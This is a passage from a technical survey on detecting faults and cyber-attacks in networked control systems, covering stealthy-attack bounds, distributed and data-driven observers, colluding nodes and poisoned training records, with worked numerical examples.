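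A bound on the divergence removes the dependence on a particular test, which *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (2018) gives as a reason for using it. Bai and colleagues consider an attacker who replaces the control inputs, and measure harm as the mean squared error in the filter's predictions of the measurements, relative to the normal variance of the residual. With m measurements, the attack can add at most

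```
m (q − 1),    where q ≥ 1 solves  q = 1 + 2ε/m + log q
```

For one measurement and ε = 0.125, the bound is 0.88. If the attacker reduces ε to a tenth of that, the bound falls only to 0.24, because it is proportional to √ε when ε is small. A designer who makes the detector more sensitive should therefore expect harm to fall less than proportionally. The attacker can do no harm at ε = 0, but the theorem assumes that the system has no invariant zeros, and so excludes the hidden dynamics described earlier.

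This bound limits the errors in the monitor's predictions but not the damage to the process. Node 2's small bias adds 0.25 to the relative squared error, well within the limit of 0.88, yet the ring's average drifts further the longer the system runs. An engineer should decide how to measure harm before relying on a bound.

### Changing the observer or the controller

When an attacker adds a constant bias to sensor readings, a Kalman filter corrects its estimate towards the biased measurements, so the residual jumps when the attack begins and then shrinks. Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, look for the observer gain that makes the least detectable bias of a given impact as easy as possible to detect. They prove that the Kalman filter is the best choice at the moment the attack starts, whichever sensors the attacker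 controls, but it is not generally the best choice afterwards.

In a simulation of a building with six rooms and three compromised sensors, the false-alarm rate was set to 0.5%. Under the worst-case bias, the Kalman filter's test statistic briefly exceeded the threshold and then fell back below it. The test statistics of two redesigned observers, each under its own worst-case bias, stayed above the threshold. The designer has to decide in advance whether to favour fast detection or lasting evidence, because a different gain is best for each.

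Another option is to accept that some attacks will go unflagged and limit what they can do. Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues (2025), in *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, rewrite a controller so that it uses the sensors differently but behaves identically when there is no noise or attack. In a simulated four-tank water system, their measure of the states an unflagged attacker could reach fell by 11% to 16% when the attack included sensor 1 or 2. An attack on sensor 4 alone did almost no harm with either version, because the original controller does not use that sensor. In a simulated attack on sensor 1, the rewritten controller kept tanks 1 and 4 closer to their normal levels, but tanks 2 and 3 strayed slightly further from theirs.

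### When good control hides the fault

A controller that compensates well for a fault can remove the evidence of it. Nguyen and Zhu (2026) call this "resilience-induced blindness" in *Detection—Control Games under Hidden Modes*. Their system switches between a normal mode and a degraded one. A detector uses measurements to update the probability of each mode, and a controller uses these probabilities to choose its commands. The controller is resilient if it keeps the system stable in both modes.

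The detector adds the log-likelihood ratio of each new measurement to its current log-odds. Nguyen and Zhu prove an upper bound on the size of this step. Part of the bound shrinks as the controller returns the state to zero faster, because the two modes predict nearly the same measurements when the state is near zero. The log-odds can therefore still favour the old mode long after the mode switches, and the controller keeps using the wrong commands during that time.

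The theorem assumes noise-free linear dynamics, a fixed belief, equal residual covariances in both modes, and bounds on the estimation error and the controller's gain. It gives only an upper limit on the evidence, so it does not prove that a more resilient controller always produces less evidence.

The evidence that performance can suffer comes from simulations. When the mode never changed, gentler controllers generally performed worse, as expected. When the mode switched every 200 steps, several gentler controllers kept the state closer to zero overall than the most aggressive one. In repeated runs with different noise, the median showed this reversal over part of the range tested, but some runs did not show it. Nguyen and Zhu plot the reversal but do not state its size.

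A system with one exactly measured state shows roughly how long detection can take. If a fault raises the state's weight on its own previous value from 1.04 to 1.24, like the first entry of the matrix in the simulation, and the controlled state keeps a fraction ρ of its value at each step, the average evidence per step is 0.02/(1 − ρ²). The log-odds must change by 9.2 to go from 99% confidence in the wrong mode to 99% in the right one. This takes about 90 steps with a gentle controller (ρ = 0.9) and about 440 with a strong one (ρ = 0.2). If the mode changes every 200 steps, the detector will usually not identify the new mode before the next change under the strong controller.

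The opposite can happen when the fault weakens an actuator. The two modes then differ in how the system responds to commands, so a controller that acts more strongly may make the fault easier to detect. Suppose the state would keep its value without control or noise, and an actuator drops to 65% of its strength. Increasing the controller's gain from 0.2 to 1 then gives about seven times as much evidence per step. This is consistent with the theorem, because another part of its bound grows with the gain. Designers should therefore check for the conflict with each kind of fault they expect.

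Nguyen and Zhu also tried multiplying each piece of evidence by 4, 6 or 8. This shortened the detection delays and partly restored the expected ranking of the controllers. But it also amplifies misleading evidence from noise, so it makes false alarms more likely, much as lowering the alarm threshold would.

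## Diagnosis with only local knowledge in large systems

The observers described so far need the full matrix A and measurements that arrive at one place in time. In a large network, either can be unavailable. For example, power lines go in and out of service, so there may be no current model of the whole grid. Ferrari, Parisini and Polycarpou (2012), in *Distributed Fault Detection and Isolation of Large-scale Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, expect any central design to run out of computing power or communication bandwidth eventually.

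A local monitor has a model of only its own surroundings, but the rest of the network still affects them. In a 100-node version of the ring with the same averaging rule, node 1 has to check node 2 using only its own value and those of nodes 2 and 100. Node 2 also averages in the value of node 3, which node 1 does not receive. If node 2's value changes unexpectedly, node 1 cannot tell a fault at node 2 from a change at node 3. Designers cancel this unmeasured influence, bound it, draw the boundaries between monitored regions where it is weak, or have monitors exchange information about it.

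### Cancelling the outside influence

The loss of a single distant line can prevent a bank of unknown-input observers built from the full model from identifying a faulty node. *Distributed Fault Detection and Isolation Resilient to Network Model Uncertainties* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2014) shows that the loss introduces a term proportional to ΔA x(t) into every estimation error, where ΔA is the difference between the real matrix and the modelled one. In a healthy network that settles into agreement, this term fades, because a line between two nodes with equal values has no effect. During a fault the nodes do not agree, so the term persists in every residual, including the one that should stay at zero to identify the faulty node. The monitoring node can still detect the fault, but only if the network stays connected, its known inputs still lead to agreement, and the monitoring node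 keeps all its neighbours.

Teixeira and colleagues address this with a smaller model that covers only the monitoring node, its neighbours and its neighbours' neighbours. Signals from the rest of the network enter this model at its outermost nodes. The observers treat those signals and the suspected fault as unknown inputs, so events further away don't affect the residuals. This requires the monitoring node to measure the outermost nodes as well as its neighbours. They prove that a larger local model would never reduce the total number of measured nodes and known links.

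In the long ring, node 1 has to read nodes 3 and 99. It can then calculate node 2's next value as the average of x_1, x_2 and x_3, and any difference between that and the value it reads is the input u_2. The result doesn't change if nodes 4 to 98 fail or are replaced. Node 1 needs the extra readings because, if it treated node 3's contribution as an unknown input, that input would enter at node 2, where the fault also enters, and an observer insensitive to one would be insensitive to the other.

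### Bounding it

In a system of connected water tanks, an engineer may know roughly how the level in one tank affects the next but have no exact formula. Ferrari and colleagues divide such nonlinear systems into subsystems, each with its own local diagnoser. Each diagnoser receives the neighbouring variables that act on its subsystem and uses a known upper bound on their effect, which may depend on the current values. It raises an alarm only if the prediction error is larger than effects within that bound could cause.

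The alarm threshold therefore changes as the system runs. Riverso, Boem and colleagues (2014), in *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration*, give a formula for it. For a variable with one diagnoser and no measurement error, it reduces to

```
threshold(t+1) = λ · threshold(t) + w(t)
```

Here w(t) is the largest effect the uncertain coupling can have at step t, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how long past errors stay in the filter. Measurement errors add further terms. The prediction error follows the same recursion with the actual effect in place of the largest possible one, so a healthy subsystem never causes an alarm.

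A threshold that allows for errors in the modelled weights would have prevented the earlier false alarm in the four-node ring, where such an error made the prediction of node 3's first update wrong by 0.8. Suppose a diagnoser for node 3 reads the states of both neighbours and has estimates of the weights that are each accurate to within 0.05. Node 3 starts 12 above each neighbour, so the first threshold is 0.05 × (12 + 12) = 1.2. The model error then causes no alarm, but neither would a real fault of 0.8. The threshold shrinks as the nodes approach agreement, and it is at most 0.03 when node 3 is within 0.3 of each neighbour.

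Riverso and colleagues show that detection is certain once the accumulated effect of a fault exceeds twice the threshold. The factor of two allows for the worst case, in which the uncertain coupling cancels as much of the fault as the bound permits. If w is constant, a constant fault must be larger than 2w per step for detection to be certain. Strong control action can also raise the threshold by multiplying the effect of measurement errors, but it may amplify the fault too, so it helps detection only if the fault's effect grows faster than the threshold.

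Ferrari and colleagues identify the type of fault by giving each diagnoser a list of possible types and an estimator for each one. *Distributed Adaptive Fault-Tolerant Control of Uncertain Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) sets out the logic for estimators that learn a fault's unknown parameters as they run. If a fault is of type s, the error of estimator s stays below that estimator's threshold. An error above the threshold therefore rules out type s, and the diagnoser decides on a type once it has ruled out all the others. The diagnoser can only choose from the list, so it may misclassify a fault that isn't on it.

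Subsystems may overlap. In Ferrari and colleagues' example with 11 tanks, three subsystems share tank 5 and two of them share tank 4, so several diagnosers can pool their evidence about a shared tank. In Riverso and colleagues' version, all the diagnosers that share a variable use the contribution of the one with the smallest current uncertainty, which keeps the threshold low.

Both designs assume that each diagnoser can measure its whole local state. Boem, Ferrari and colleagues extend the approach in two papers. *A Distributed Fault Detection Methodology* covers partial measurements, and *A Distributed Networked Approach for Fault Detection of Large-Scale Systems* covers measurements that arrive late or at different rates.

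### Groups with weak links between them

Some networks consist of tightly linked groups with only weak links between them. Pasqualetti, Carli and colleagues, in *Identifying Cyber Attacks via Local Model Information*, use this structure by splitting the matrix of weights:

```
A = A_d + ε Δ
```

A_d contains only the links within groups, with each row adjusted so that it still sums to one. The second term restores the links between groups, and ε measures their strength. In a procedure called Local Identification, each node designs its residual generators from its own group's block of A_d, as if the group were isolated, and runs them on the real network. Because of the weak links between groups, the residual of a healthy node is not exactly zero, so a node counts as misbehaving only if its residual exceeds a threshold.

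Their example has seven nodes. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form one group, in which each averages all three values, and nodes 4 to 7 form another. Weak links with weight ε join node 2 to node 4 and node 3 to node 7. Node 1 reads its whole group, so a simple test is to compare each neighbour's new value with the group's previous average m(t):

```
x_2(t+1) − m(t) = u_2(t) + ε (x_4(t) − x_2(t))
x_3(t+1) − m(t) = u_3(t) + ε (x_7(t) − x_3(t))
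```

If ε is 0.01 and no two values differ by more than 10, the weak links contribute at most 0.1 to either residual. With a threshold of 0.1, node 1 never flags a healthy neighbour and always detects an input larger than 0.2, because the weak links can cancel at most 0.1 of it.

The method also needs an upper limit on misbehaviour in other groups. If node 7 jumps to a value 50 above node 3's, the residual for node 3 becomes 0.5 and node 1 wrongly identifies node 3 as misbehaving. Pasqualetti and colleagues therefore guarantee identification only for inputs between a floor and a ceiling. For the filters in their example, with nodes 2 and 7 misbehaving, node 1 identifies node 2 within two steps if the floor is more than 47ε times the ceiling. This is possible only if ε is below 1/47, or about 2%. At ε = 0.001, the guarantee covers inputs from about 5% of the ceiling up to the ceiling itself.

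To handle three misbehaving nodes out of 100, Complete Identification needs about 3.8 million sets of suspects at each node. If the network splits into ten weakly linked groups of ten, each node needs only 126 sets, and the limit of three misbehaving nodes applies to each group separately. Each group must be well enough connected, and the method assumes that the division into groups is given.

### Area monitors that exchange estimates

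A power grid often has several control centres, each responsible for one area. If they do not communicate, each can treat the signals from other areas as unknown inputs. Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that a centre then cannot detect an attack on the nodes at its own boundary, because the unknown signals enter there too. It also cannot detect attacks in other areas.

Their alternative is for the centres to rebuild the central filter together. Each centre needs the model of its own area and of the links into it. For a given stretch of recorded time, the centres do the following:

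1. Each centre runs its own filter over the whole stretch, using a guess for the neighbouring areas' states.
2. It sends its estimated trajectory to the areas that its own area affects.
3. It runs the same stretch again with the trajectories it has received, and the exchange repeats.

The estimates converge to those of a single filter for the whole system if

```
ρ( (jωI − A_D − GC)⁻¹ A_C ) < 1     for every frequency ω
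```

A_D contains the links within areas, A_C contains the links between them, and G contains the gains each centre uses to correct its estimate from its own measurements. ρ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. In effect, the condition requires that an error a centre sends out come back smaller. Weak links between areas also help, and each centre can check a stricter version of the condition by itself. The formula is for ordinary differential equations, but the paper's version also covers the algebraic equations of a power grid.

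If the initial state is known, the converged residuals reveal every attack that a central monitor could detect, but the centres have to communicate repeatedly and synchronously. If each round left 90% of the error, reducing it to 1% of its initial value would take 44 rounds.

To identify the area under attack, each centre also estimates as much of its own area's state as it can without relying on its neighbours, and sends them the estimate with a description of what it could not determine. The neighbours then treat only the undetermined part as unknown. If one area is under attack, its own residual becomes nonzero, and the residuals of the areas it affects are either all zero, if its estimate is still correct, or all nonzero, if it is not. An area is therefore safe if its own residual is zero, or if some of the areas it affects have zero residuals and others do not.

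Once the centres have found the corrupted area, the search for corrupted components can be limited to that area. With 100 states, 100 measurements and three corrupted components, a central search needs 1,313,400 filters. If the system is divided into ten equal areas and all three components lie in one of them, 1,140 filters are enough. When several areas are corrupted, the method works if at least two safe areas separate any two corrupted ones.

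Pasqualetti, Carli and colleagues give some of the network's nodes a similar role. These trusted "leaders" have better computers and their own communication network. Each leader calculates the set of initial states that could explain its recent readings and passes this set to neighbouring leaders, which keep only the states also in their own sets. If no state remains, some node must be misbehaving. Unlike Local Identification, this method puts no limits on the size of the inputs, but as described it only detects misbehaviour and does not identify the nodes responsible.

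Using more leaders also makes reconstructing the initial state less sensitive to errors. In an 81-node grid, reconstruction from one leader's readings can magnify relative errors by a factor of about 10¹⁴, which makes the result useless. With nine leaders, the factor is about 100.

### Results in simulated networks

| Study | Network | Misbehaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teixeira and colleagues | 118-bus grid; bus 19 uses a local model with 26 of the 236 states | Oscillating fault at bus 15 from 20 seconds | Bus 19 identifies bus 15 |
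| Pasqualetti and colleagues, area monitors | 118-bus grid in five areas | Random errors of up to 0.5 radians in all generator angle readings of one area from 30 seconds | The centres detect the attack, using 100 rounds of exchange |
| Pasqualetti and colleagues, leaders | Square grids of 36 to 3,600 nodes, with one leader per 9 or 25 nodes | Random input between 0 and 1 at one node | The leaders detect it, and beyond a certain network size the time needed stops growing |

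The leader study is the best evidence that local diagnosis can scale. The number of readings needed to reconstruct the state levelled off at three per leader with blocks of nine nodes and at seven with blocks of 25, so a leader does not need to know a larger part of the network as the network grows.

Neither power-grid study gives a detection delay, a false-alarm rate or a rate of missed faults. Teixeira and colleagues leave noise and the choice of thresholds to future work. The area study used a severe attack of 0.5 radians, almost 29 degrees, that affected every generator reading in the area. These simulations confirm that the methods work as designed, but an operator could not use them to predict how often the alarm would be wrong.

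The distributed unknown-input observers of Zhao and colleagues (2025, 2026) exchange estimates while the system runs, without repeating a recorded stretch of data. But each observer estimates the whole system's state, so its size still grows with the network.

### Adding and removing subsystems

Local design makes it easier to change a system while it is running. In Riverso and colleagues' plug-and-play scheme, a subsystem can join or leave without a redesign of the whole system. Only the controllers and diagnosers of subsystems that affect it or are affected by it may need retuning.

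When a diagnoser detects a fault, the scheme disconnects the faulty subsystem. The diagnosers of the subsystems it affected set its signals to zero, and diagnosers that shared a variable with it stop using its estimates. Once repaired, the subsystem can rejoin. Before each disconnection or reconnection, an automatic test checks whether the local controllers can still keep every state within its limits, and the procedure stops if they cannot.

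The guarantees cover stability during these changes and the absence of false alarms. They rely on known bounds for every disturbance and measurement error, and if a bound is too low, the scheme could disconnect a healthy subsystem. The scheme also cannot keep a faulty subsystem running in a restricted mode, which might be preferable for a power station that many customers depend on.

### Neighbours that check one another

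Node 1 needed a direct reading of node 3 to check node 2 in the long ring. If it has no such sensor, node 2 can forward node 3's value along with its own. Node 1 then recalculates node 2's update from the forwarded value c_3. This is a two-hop scheme, because information travels over two links. The result of the check is

```
x_2(t+1) − (x_1(t) + x_2(t) + c_3(t)) / 3 = u_2(t) + (x_3(t) − c_3(t)) / 3
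```

The check can miss a fault because it relies partly on data from the node being checked. If node 2 adds 0.5 to its update and forwards a value for node 3 that is 1.5 too high, the check still gives zero. With broadcast messages, node 3 also receives the false value and detects the error. Over separate links, node 2 can send each neighbour a false value for the other, so both checks give zero.

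Even with broadcast, node 1 cannot tell whether node 2 forwarded a false value or node 3 is making a false accusation. Node 4 reads node 3 directly and could confirm the true value, but its message would have to pass through 96 other nodes to avoid nodes 2 and 3.

No simple voting rule solves this. If one accusation is enough to exclude a node, a malicious node 3 can have a healthy node 2 removed. If exclusion requires accusations from both neighbours, a malicious node 2 can stay in the network, because only node 3 notices the false value. If nodes 2 and 3 collude and node 3 does not report the false value, no check within two hops reveals anything.

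Digital signatures help against a single malicious node. If node 3 signs each value together with the time step, node 2 cannot alter it or substitute an old one, and node 1 can do the whole check alone. A colluding node 3 could still sign a false value. Measuring node 3's state directly, as in Teixeira and colleagues' method, avoids this problem as long as the sensor does not rely on what node 3 transmits.

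The checking node may also misbehave. In Teixeira's scheme, each monitor is watched by another, but this is only a partial safeguard. A monitor can follow its update rule perfectly and still report false residuals, which its neighbour's observers would not detect.

Area monitors have the same weakness, because the rule for clearing an area relies on honest reports from the control centres. A malicious centre could report a zero residual for its own area and send a false estimate to only one neighbour. That neighbour's residual would become nonzero while those of the areas around it stayed at zero, so the rule would clear the malicious centre and implicate the neighbour. In the plug-and-play scheme, a diagnoser that reported a very small uncertainty could cause every diagnoser sharing its variable to use its estimate.

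In *A distributed fault detection scheme in disturbed heterogeneous networked systems*, Taoufik, Defoort and colleagues (2021) avoid exchanging estimates between observers because one wrong estimate would compromise the neighbouring observers, which would then compromise their own neighbours. Each node receives only its neighbours' measurements and control commands. The size of its observer depends on how many neighbours it has, not on the size of the network.

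This check tests whether a neighbour's motion fits the commands the neighbour reports, but not whether those commands follow from the messages the neighbour received. A vehicle that computes the wrong command, reports it accurately and carries it out would therefore pass. Detecting that error requires information from nodes two hops away.

A node can limit the harm from lying checkers by acting only on its own checks, so that false accusations have no effect. In the long ring, node 3 would stop using node 2's values after catching the false one. But node 1, whose own check gave zero, would keep averaging in node 2's values.

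## Diagnosis from data without a known model

A local monitor needs fewer weights than a central one, but the engineer must still know them. For an old plant, or a network built from several manufacturers' parts, the engineer may have only a record of the system's healthy behavior. If the system is linear and the record is varied enough, the record can replace the model.

### Willems' fundamental lemma

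This claim rests on the fundamental lemma, which Jan Willems and three co-authors published in 2005. The lemma concerns windows, which are short stretches of commands and readings. In a linear system, adding two possible windows or multiplying one by a constant gives another possible window. The possible windows of a given length therefore form a subspace, and a long enough record can contain windows that span it.

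Take a single node that keeps half its value at each step and adds a known command v(t), so that x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + v(t). The monitor reads y(t) = x(t) and has this record:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command v | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Reading y | 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

Cutting the record into overlapping windows of two steps and writing each window as a column gives

```
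      | 8  0  0  8 |   v(t)
H  =  | 0  0  8  0 |   v(t+1)
      | 0  8  4  2 |   y(t)
      | 8  4  2  9 |   y(t+1)
```

A matrix built from overlapping windows in this way is a Hankel matrix. This one has rank 3, because the last column is the first plus a quarter of the second. The subspace of possible windows also has dimension 3, because a window of L steps depends on L commands and the n numbers in the initial state, here 2 + 1. Every two-step window that the node can produce is therefore a combination of these four columns, even though the matrix was built without using the weight of 1/2.

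The commands have to vary enough for this to work. A command sequence is persistently exciting of order K if its own Hankel matrix with K rows has linearly independent rows. For K = 3, the recorded commands give

```
| 8  0  0 |
| 0  0  8 |
| 0  8  0 |
```

The rows are independent, so the command signal is persistently exciting of order at least 3. With one command signal, order K requires at least 2K − 1 steps, so order 3 requires at least five. By the lemma, if the commands can steer the system to any state and are persistently exciting of order L + n, the recorded windows of length L span all possible windows of that length.

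This condition guarantees success from every initial state, which is more than an engineer usually needs. *A note on input signal generators* (Yang and Lee, 2026) studies systems with one command and one reading, where the commands follow a linear rule, as sums of sine waves do. It shows that order L is enough for almost all systems and initial states if the record is long enough. In the example, commands that alternate between 3 and 0 have order 2. If the node starts at exactly 2, its readings alternate between 2 and 4, and the windows span only two dimensions. From any other start, the readings also contain a fading transient, which adds the third dimension. A start very close to 2 would satisfy the rank condition, but noise could easily hide the transient.

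### Distance from the fault-free record

The lemma leads directly to a detector. For each new window, the monitor finds the nearest combination of the recorded columns and uses the distance to it as the residual. Markovsky, Muixí and colleagues, in *A behavioral approach to direct data-driven fault detection*, take this approach. For the single node, only one direction is perpendicular to every column of H, so the distance is

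```
residual = | 2 y(t+1) − y(t) − 2 v(t) | / 3
```

With no command, a healthy node goes from 6 to 3 and the residual is 0. If the node sticks at 6, the residual is 2.

The expression inside the bars is a parity equation, obtained here from data. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, such a window can provide the same residuals as the parity method. With m measurements and a sufficiently long window of s steps, there are sm − n independent equations, so a longer window provides more checks.

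The data need not come from a planned experiment. Markovsky and colleagues distinguish a system's response with no input, with a known input, and with an unknown input. The last case matters for structures that engineers cannot take out of service, such as a bridge under traffic.

### The same limits as a monitor with a model

*Data-Driven Attack Detection for Linear Systems* (Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2020) shows that, in a noise-free linear system, a monitor without a model can detect every attack that a monitor with a model would detect, once it has enough attack-free data. The monitor uses only the readings of a network that runs without commands. It arranges them in a Hankel matrix, finds the subspace that the columns span, and fits a linear rule that predicts each window of readings from the one before. It treats any departure from the prediction as an attack.

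Two numbers determine how long the monitor has to wait. The observability index ν is the number of successive readings needed to learn as much about the state as the sensors can reveal. The excitability index μ is the largest number of independent directions that the state can visit in one run without inputs. A monitor with a model is ready after ν steps, and one without a model is ready after ν + μ steps. For node 1 in the ring, ν is 2 and μ is 3, so the monitor waits two steps with a model and five without one.

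Each monitor detects any attack that begins after this wait, unless the attack leaves every reading unchanged. An observer that knows the initial state has the same limit, as described earlier. Nodes 2 and 4 can no longer hide their inputs, but nodes 2, 3 and 4 together still can.

In a simulation with 50 states and ten sensors, the monitor with a model was ready after 15 steps. The monitor without a model needed at least 65 steps in theory but took 164, because ν and μ were unknown and its window length was set by a rule of thumb. Both monitors then detected a single unit pulse at step 249.

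The record's content matters as well as its length. In the healthy run where node 3 starts at 12 and the others at 0, nodes 2 and 4 always have equal values, so the windows span only three of four possible dimensions. This causes no false alarms while the same run continues, because the healthy ring stays within those three dimensions. But if the ring restarts with different values at nodes 2 and 4, its windows fall outside the recorded span and cause a false alarm.

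A longer run would not help because, with equal weights, the ring has the eigenvalue 1/3 twice, and a single run without commands can show only one combination of the two corresponding directions. A second record in which nodes 2 and 4 start at different values would supply the missing dimension. Varied commands at node 2 or node 4 during the original run would also supply it, because they make the two nodes' values differ. Commands at nodes 1 and 3 would not help, however varied, because they affect nodes 2 and 4 equally.

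### Building an unknown-input observer from data

The distance from healthy behaviour is enough to detect a fault but not to identify the faulty node. Fattore and Valcher (2024), in *A data-driven approach to UIO-based fault diagnosis*, identify faulty actuators by constructing an unknown-input observer from recorded data. An actuator fault adds an unwanted signal where a command enters the system. The system also has disturbances, which the observer has to ignore.

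Suppose an operator can send commands to nodes 1 and 2 of the ring, and an unmeasured disturbance acts on node 4. The fault-free record must contain the commands, node 1's readings and the whole state, which requires a temporary sensor on node 3. The record need not include the disturbance, but the designer must know the number of independent disturbances or estimate it from several records.

Let V, X and Y hold the recorded commands, states and readings, with one column per step, and let X⁺ and Y⁺ hold the states and readings one step later. With n states, q actuators and h disturbances, the designer checks two ranks:

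```
rank | X  |  =  n + q + h
     | Y⁺ |

     | zX − X⁺ |
rank |    Y    |  =  n + q + h     for every complex z ≠ 0
     |    V    |
```

The first condition ensures that each actuator and each disturbance affects the next readings in its own way. The second excludes every hidden motion except those that stop completely after a few steps, so the observer's initial error can reach zero. In the ring, both ranks must be 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, which requires at least seven recorded transitions.

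These checks are conclusive only if the commands, disturbances and states varied independently during the recording. When h is known, the designer can test this without measuring the disturbance by checking that V, X and X⁺ stacked together have rank n + q + h. If the designer estimates h from the same records, the estimate misses any disturbance that never occurred in them, and the observer may later mistake that disturbance for a fault.

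To construct the observer, the algorithm looks for fixed matrices that satisfy

```
X⁺ = T_1 V + T_2 Y + T_3 X + T_4 Y⁺
```

This equation gives the next state without using the disturbance. In the ring, T_4 can take node 4's next value directly from its next reading, and the other terms reproduce the averaging at nodes 1, 2 and 3. The record does not separate node 4's rule from the disturbance there, so it cannot determine the full model. The observer doesn't use that rule, so it can exist even when the model is not identifiable.

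Once the initial error has vanished, the first residual (the reading minus the prediction) after a fault f is CT_1 f. The vector f has one entry per actuator, and the monitor can solve for it because the columns of CT_1 are independent. In the ring, the residual is (f_1, f_2, 0), so (0, 0.5, 0) means that node 2's actuator added 0.5, and (0.3, 0.5, 0) means that both actuators failed. At later steps, the monitor first subtracts the continuing effects of the faults it has already found.

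This scheme would not work for an actuator at node 3, because the actuator's effect takes two steps to reach the readings. The first rank would be too low, so the engineer would discover the problem from the data before relying on the observer.

Fattore and Valcher tested the method on a simulated system with five states, one actuator and two disturbances, using 150 steps of recorded data. The observer's initial error vanished after three steps. The fault began later, and the estimate matched it exactly, even though one disturbance now ranged up to 5, compared with 2 in the recorded data. The simulation had no measurement noise, so it confirms the algebra but does not show how accurate the estimates would be in a real plant.

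Other designs relax some of these requirements. In *Behaviors, trajectories and data*, Disarò and Valcher (2024) construct unknown-input observers from data when the disturbance also corrupts the readings. *Data-Driven Fault Isolation in Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2025) removes the need to record the state, with a filter that uses only commands and readings from noisy, fault-free operation. Its conditions for telling faults apart can also be checked on the data, though the theory behind them assumes no noise.

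### Noisy records

The simplest form of the distance test fails with even slight noise. Suppose the last reading in the single-node record is 9.1 instead of 9. The matrix H then has rank 4, so its columns span every possible window, including the stuck node's (0, 0, 6, 6). Multiplying the last column by 30 and adding suitable multiples of the other columns reproduces that window. The distance is zero for every window, so the detector never raises an alarm.

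Li and colleagues handle this with a singular value decomposition, which sorts the directions in the record by strength. With one command, healthy behaviour accounts for s + n directions in windows of s steps. Their method keeps that many of the strongest directions and attributes the rest, called the residual subspace, to noise. The residual is the part of a new window that lies in this subspace. In the example, dropping the weakest of the four directions makes the test work again, with the stuck window at a distance of 1.99 and the healthy window from 6 to 3 at about 0.01.

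The designer then needs a threshold. If the noise is Gaussian, a chi-squared test on the residual is enough. Otherwise, Li and colleagues propose fitting a boundary around the fault-free residuals that leaves a few outliers outside.

Noise also tilts the estimated subspace, which causes both false alarms and missed faults. The paper estimates the tilt from the data as the square of the largest discarded singular value divided by the square of the smallest one kept. For a short record, this ratio can greatly underestimate the tilt because it leaves out the chance correlation between the noise and the signal. In the example, the ratio is about 0.00005, whereas the actual tilt is about 0.003. The correlation averages out in a long record if the noise is independent of the commands.

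*The Intrinsic State Variable in Fundamental Lemma* (2025) lists other remedies for noise, including averaging several trajectories, using known noise statistics, and applying a stochastic version of the lemma. These remedies make noisy data usable, but guarantees that are exact without noise become approximate.

### Direct and indirect methods

An indirect method identifies a model from the recorded data and then applies the model-based tools described earlier, while a direct method builds the detector from the data without identifying a model. The main argument for direct methods is that errors in an identified model can spread into the fault estimates and are hard to control once they do. *Direct identification of fault estimation filter for sensor faults* (2015) adds that skipping the model simplifies the design. An advantage of indirect methods is that a model with few parameters makes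 better use of scarce data.

*Direct vs Indirect Methods for Behavior-based Attack Detection* (Gadginmath, Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2022) compares direct and indirect attack detection on noisy systems. Both detectors put the commands and readings from a detection period into a vector Z and raise an alarm if ZᵀS⁻¹Z is too large. S is the covariance of Z in healthy operation, so this is the chi-squared test applied to the raw data. The direct method calculates S from repeated fault-free experiments. The indirect method fits a linear rule that predicts each short stretch of data from the previous one, then derives S from that rule.

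They simulated a system with three states, one command and one reading. S has 105 distinct entries to estimate for a detection period of seven steps, and 406 for 14 steps. As expected, the indirect method was better with few experiments, and the direct method overtook it as their number grew. This took more experiments when the detection period was longer or the commands were weaker relative to the noise.

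The indirect method's advantage with little data is easy to explain, but its disadvantage with more data may be partly due to this particular design. The printed formula for its covariance combines matrices whose dimensions do not match. The error bound also levels off above zero, although the paper argues that the estimate converges to the true covariance. A better indirect method might keep its lead as the amount of data grows. The comparison used only one kind of attack, random noise added to both the command and the reading.

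The method of Li and colleagues falls between the two. It never calculates A, B or C, but the designer must know the number of states to decide how many directions to keep. They compare it with an older direct method that predicts only the readings and uses the prediction error as the residual. They think the older residual works well for added inputs, but that a residual that also covers the commands is better at detecting faults that change the system's parameters, such as a weakened actuator.

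The paper also points out that its residual has more components. This is weak evidence of better detection, since the extra components also carry noise and raise the threshold of a chi-squared test. The paper gives no simulation or experiment to test whether detection improves.

### Faults and false data in the training record

All these methods treat the recorded data as fault-free, so a fault in the data can count as normal behavior. Krishnan and Pasqualetti note that their monitor cannot detect any attack during the initial learning period. Suppose node 3 in the ring is already jammed at 12 when node 1 starts recording. The jammed ring also follows a linear rule, in which node 3 keeps its value, and the monitor fits that rule perfectly. It would raise no alarm until someone repaired node 3.

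A short fault is easier to find because, in a noise-free record, it usually raises the rank of the Hankel matrix above L + n, so an engineer who knows n can detect it. A fault that lasts throughout the recording may leave the rank unchanged. For example, if the single node's actuator delivers only half of every command, the recorded windows still span a three-dimensional space, but a different one from the space they would span with a healthy actuator. An engineer can find such a fault only with information from outside the record, such as a test of the actuator or data from before it failed.

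Deliberate changes to the record are harder to rule out. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) shows that altered records can distort a fitted model and still pass classical statistical tests. Russo recommends combining such tests with prior knowledge of the system and its signals, but this does not guarantee detection. The true model can sometimes be recovered, for instance when only a limited number of sensors are falsified and the remaining data are informative enough. There is no general remedy against someone who can change the whole record.

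### Nonlinear and changing systems

The fundamental lemma requires sums and multiples of healthy windows to be healthy too, which is not true of a nonlinear system. Suppose the single node cannot exceed 10. If it is at 9 and receives a command of 8, it goes to 10 instead of the 12.5 that the linear rule gives. The resulting window is about 1.7 from the recorded span, almost as far as the stuck node's window at 2, although nothing has failed.

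Small movements around one operating point may be close enough to linear for the methods to work. For larger movements, engineers often train neural networks to predict healthy behaviour, as in the earlier example of the camera-guided robot arm. Krishnan and Pasqualetti observe that the success of such detectors varies and that their performance lacks a theoretical explanation. They also leave systems whose rules change over time to future work. For example, if an engineer retunes a network's weights, data recorded beforehand no longer describe its current behaviour.

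One workaround is to keep a separate record for each operating range or configuration. The monitor must then select the record that applies, and each added record expands the behaviour it accepts as healthy. For example, if a node's output is constant in one permitted configuration, a fault that jams the node at a constant value may look like a legitimate change of configuration.

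## Whether learned agents have a nominal model

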